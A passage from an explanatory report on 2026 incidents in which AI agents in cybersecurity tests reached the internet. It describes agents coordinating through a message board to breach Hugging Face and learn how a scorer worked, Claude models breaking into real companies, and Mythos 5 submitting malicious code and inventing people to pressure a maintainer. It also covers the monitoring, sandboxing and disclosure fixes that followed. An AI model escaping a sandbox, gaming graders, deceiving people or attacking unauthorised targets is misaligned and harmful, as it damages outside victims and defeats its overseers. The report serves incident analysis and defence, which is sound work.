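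- **5 July:** After the service crashed, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the flaw that the agents had used and resumed testing on 7 July.

The agents were back on the internet on 8 July. Detection worked in June and early July, but the response was too weak. OpenAI says incident response leaders didn't understand the message board's significance at the time.

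Much of the trouble came from tasks that may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were more likely to join in the longer OpenAI let them work.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI had intended to keep all the agents isolated from one another.

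METR and OpenAI differ on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI first said they were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained in the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

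The investigation also showed that safeguards can hinder defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its records of more than 17,000 attack events with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. It had to use GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. A test of those safeguards that used only attackers' requests would count every block as a success, so it would miss this problem.

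### Anthropic's three incidents and a fourth

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident.

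| Model | Runs | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, taking credentials and reaching several hundred rows of customer-facing systems' data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
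| An internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that it was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

Irregular, an outside company, had built all four tests, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so the models could reach the internet without escaping from anything. The models in the first three incidents mostly used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords.

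On 23 July, Anthropic began its review and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. It identified the three incidents the next day. By 30 July it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The first search was incomplete because the AI agent it relied on overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, and one contained the Opus 4.6 incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

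Finding the known cases is a useful but inconclusive check on the search. A Claude model reviewing Claude's reasoning may accept the same bad arguments, as Anthropic's monitor did with Mythos 5.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described a third case in its *Incident Report* (2026). AISI had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given the models internet access, to match what a human attacker would have, and had switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking.

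Agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations without AISI's authorisation, across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and someone else who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

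AISI discovered the behaviour on 28 July because its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. It ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. But the behaviour had started on 25 July, and the monitoring was for general security, not designed to follow the test. An agent that did the same things without Tor might have gone unnoticed for longer.

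### Isolation, monitoring and scope

The three organisations' isolation failed in different ways.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why agents could reach the internet | They exploited a flaw in a shared service | Someone left the connection open by mistake | AISI allowed it on purpose |
| First sign that led to discovery | Alerts at Hugging Face and, separately, at OpenAI | A search of old transcripts | An alert about outgoing data |
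| Time from first break-in or unsanctioned action to discovery by the tester | About 9 days | Up to 7 months | About 3 days |

A stronger sandbox would have helped OpenAI but not AISI, which had allowed the internet access. It would have helped Anthropic only if someone had also checked the connection. OpenAI now requires risky research code to run in virtual machines, with separate network controls around the machine and the wider cluster, so that one failure doesn't let the code escape. AISI now requires a reason each time internet access is granted. In October, AISI (2026) adopted the principle that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

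Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. The company now asks outside testers, before each evaluation, to verify that the environment is sealed and to have the model look for a way out under close supervision.

Instead of evaluations, OpenAI had mostly monitored agents that write code for its staff. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the evaluations had run. It has since built a classifier that checks for attempts to escape or unexpected internet access. When the classifier finds either, it blocks the action before it is carried out, ends the task and alerts a person.

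OpenAI's new monitors read the models' reasoning and actions, and the most serious alerts reach staff at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, staff let a suspicious run continue. If most alerts are false, which is common when real attacks are rare, the rule will take up a lot of staff time and may pause harmless work. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. The system will probably do less well in the next incident, because OpenAI designed it after studying this one.

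The prompts also didn't set clear limits for the agents. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, which was false, and didn't say which systems it was allowed to attack. Anthropic now recommends instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", over claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if someone leaves the connection open. AISI hadn't told its agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

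Impossible tasks contributed to agents' misbehaviour in all three organisations' tests. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task appear to have no permitted solution. Agents also misbehaved in some runs where they could have solved the task as intended, so checking that every task is solvable will help but won't be enough.

The other gap was in what the developers had tested for. Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and looked partly real and partly simulated. It has now turned its own incident into such a test. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%, so the problem remained in models that Anthropic had trained since.

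### Disputes over blame

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It said the models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones because the prompts had ruled out internet access. In September, it withdrew much of this defence and said it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

Anthropic reran the models from points within the original transcripts, changing the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when given clearer signs that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model had stopped in the original run, which Anthropic had cited as a hopeful sign about newer models, but it continued in most of the reruns. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real but assumed that the test permitted the attack. It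 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, reached similar conclusions about AISI's case. In simulated versions of the test, Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but other companies' models gave similar results, so Anthropic's training can't be the whole explanation.

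AISI and Anthropic disagree on why newer models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents the possible explanations as better training or greater awareness of being tested. Simulated reruns are poor evidence for deciding between them. In Anthropic's tests, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers still treat such actions as important evidence of a problem, because a model may make the same claim when the targets are real.

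The network and the models were both at fault in Anthropic's case. Either a sealed network or models that stopped at the first real system would alone have prevented the break-ins. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. In a statement in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, Irregular stresses the complexity of the field and the need for more carefully controlled tests, and promises a white paper.

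Outsiders have had limited means of checking these accounts. For METR's investigation of OpenAI, three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the missed warning in May and OpenAI's later response. It could also redact anything that wasn't public, though METR says it noted any redaction that mattered to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, and it acknowledges that it didn't want to deter companies from inviting investigators in future. These are reasons for caution, although OpenAI shared about 1,300 transcripts and the findings were unflattering. Forlini also notes that OpenAI's own report omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents, so outsiders can't judge how clearly the prompt set the limits.

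Anthropic's later agreement with METR appears broader. It runs for at least eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information.

### How findings reach other defenders

Organisations can build tests from each other's discoveries only if they hear about them. In July 2026 the news spread quickly. Hugging Face's announcement helped OpenAI identify its own agents as the intruders, and OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic's search two days later. Anthropic has since built simulations that draw on the OpenAI and AISI incidents. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI went back through about 40,000 of its older transcripts. METR (2026) made an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

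People who find flaws in ordinary software usually follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure. They tell the maker privately, the maker prepares a fix, and the details become public afterwards. OpenAI did this with the flaws its agents had found in JFrog's Artifactory, the product behind its software service. Other companies that use Artifactory benefit from the fixes even if they never run a language model. Disclosure and bug bounties work best for flaws that someone can reproduce and the company can repair.

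This system is poorly suited to a model's tendency to ignore limits. Developers have no single faulty line of code to correct, the behaviour may appear in one run out of thousands, and a retrained model may still show some of it. Customers and other developers need to know about it before anyone has a complete fix.

Victims also need to be told quickly, but they may be hard to reach, as Anthropic found with one of the three affected organisations. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript but withheld others to protect the companies involved. The full records would help other developers build better tests, but could also expose the victims' weaknesses.

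Incident databases collect cases after they become public. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* covers the AISI case and makes it easier to find alongside others. Such entries are useful for spotting patterns but not for exact details. For example, this one says the behaviour started on 26 July, a day later than AISI does. Readers also cannot calculate how often incidents happen from these databases, because they contain only incidents that somebody noticed and reported.

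METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst. The researchers would need to run the models involved and analyse training data. That access carries its own risk, as thieves stole one of METR's API keys in March 2026, although it worked only for public models.

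### What official texts require

Official texts call for parts of the same combination of testing, mitigation and detection, but they differ in how binding and how finished they are.

| Text | Status | Main contribution to security |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning | Published in March 2025; voluntary | Common names for attacks and mitigations, with the mitigations' limits |
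| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft issued in December 2025; voluntary | Priorities for protecting AI systems, detecting attacks and recovering from them |
| NIST's control overlays for AI | Proposed in a concept paper in August 2025; voluntary for private companies | Versions of NIST's existing security controls for particular uses, such as agents |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law adopted in 2024, with these duties originally due in August 2026 | Cybersecurity for high-risk systems |
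| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In application since August 2025 | Testing, incident reporting and security for the most powerful general-purpose models |

NIST's taxonomy helps testers specify which attack they mean, but it doesn't set a pass mark. The Cyber AI Profile is closer to a plan for a whole organisation and follows NIST's general cybersecurity framework, which covers governance, identifying risks, protection, detection, response and recovery. The overlays would be more specific, since a company using a single agent needs different controls from one that develops models. With all three, the company has to decide how much evidence is enough.

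Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as some of those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to resist outsiders' attempts to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as data poisoning. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems to as late as December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

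Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Their providers must carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. This comes closest to requiring the full cycle, because providers must share what they learn from an incident with a regulator as well as their own testers.

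The Act might still not have required reports of all the 2026 incidents. It defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. AISI found no such harm, although the attempted attack was among the most informative incidents of the year. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It is debatable whether a closed test becomes a real-world one when the agents escape.

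Two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, citing the Hugging Face breach. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems. Such a switch would help only if staff decided to use it, and on 27 June OpenAI's staff let the run continue.
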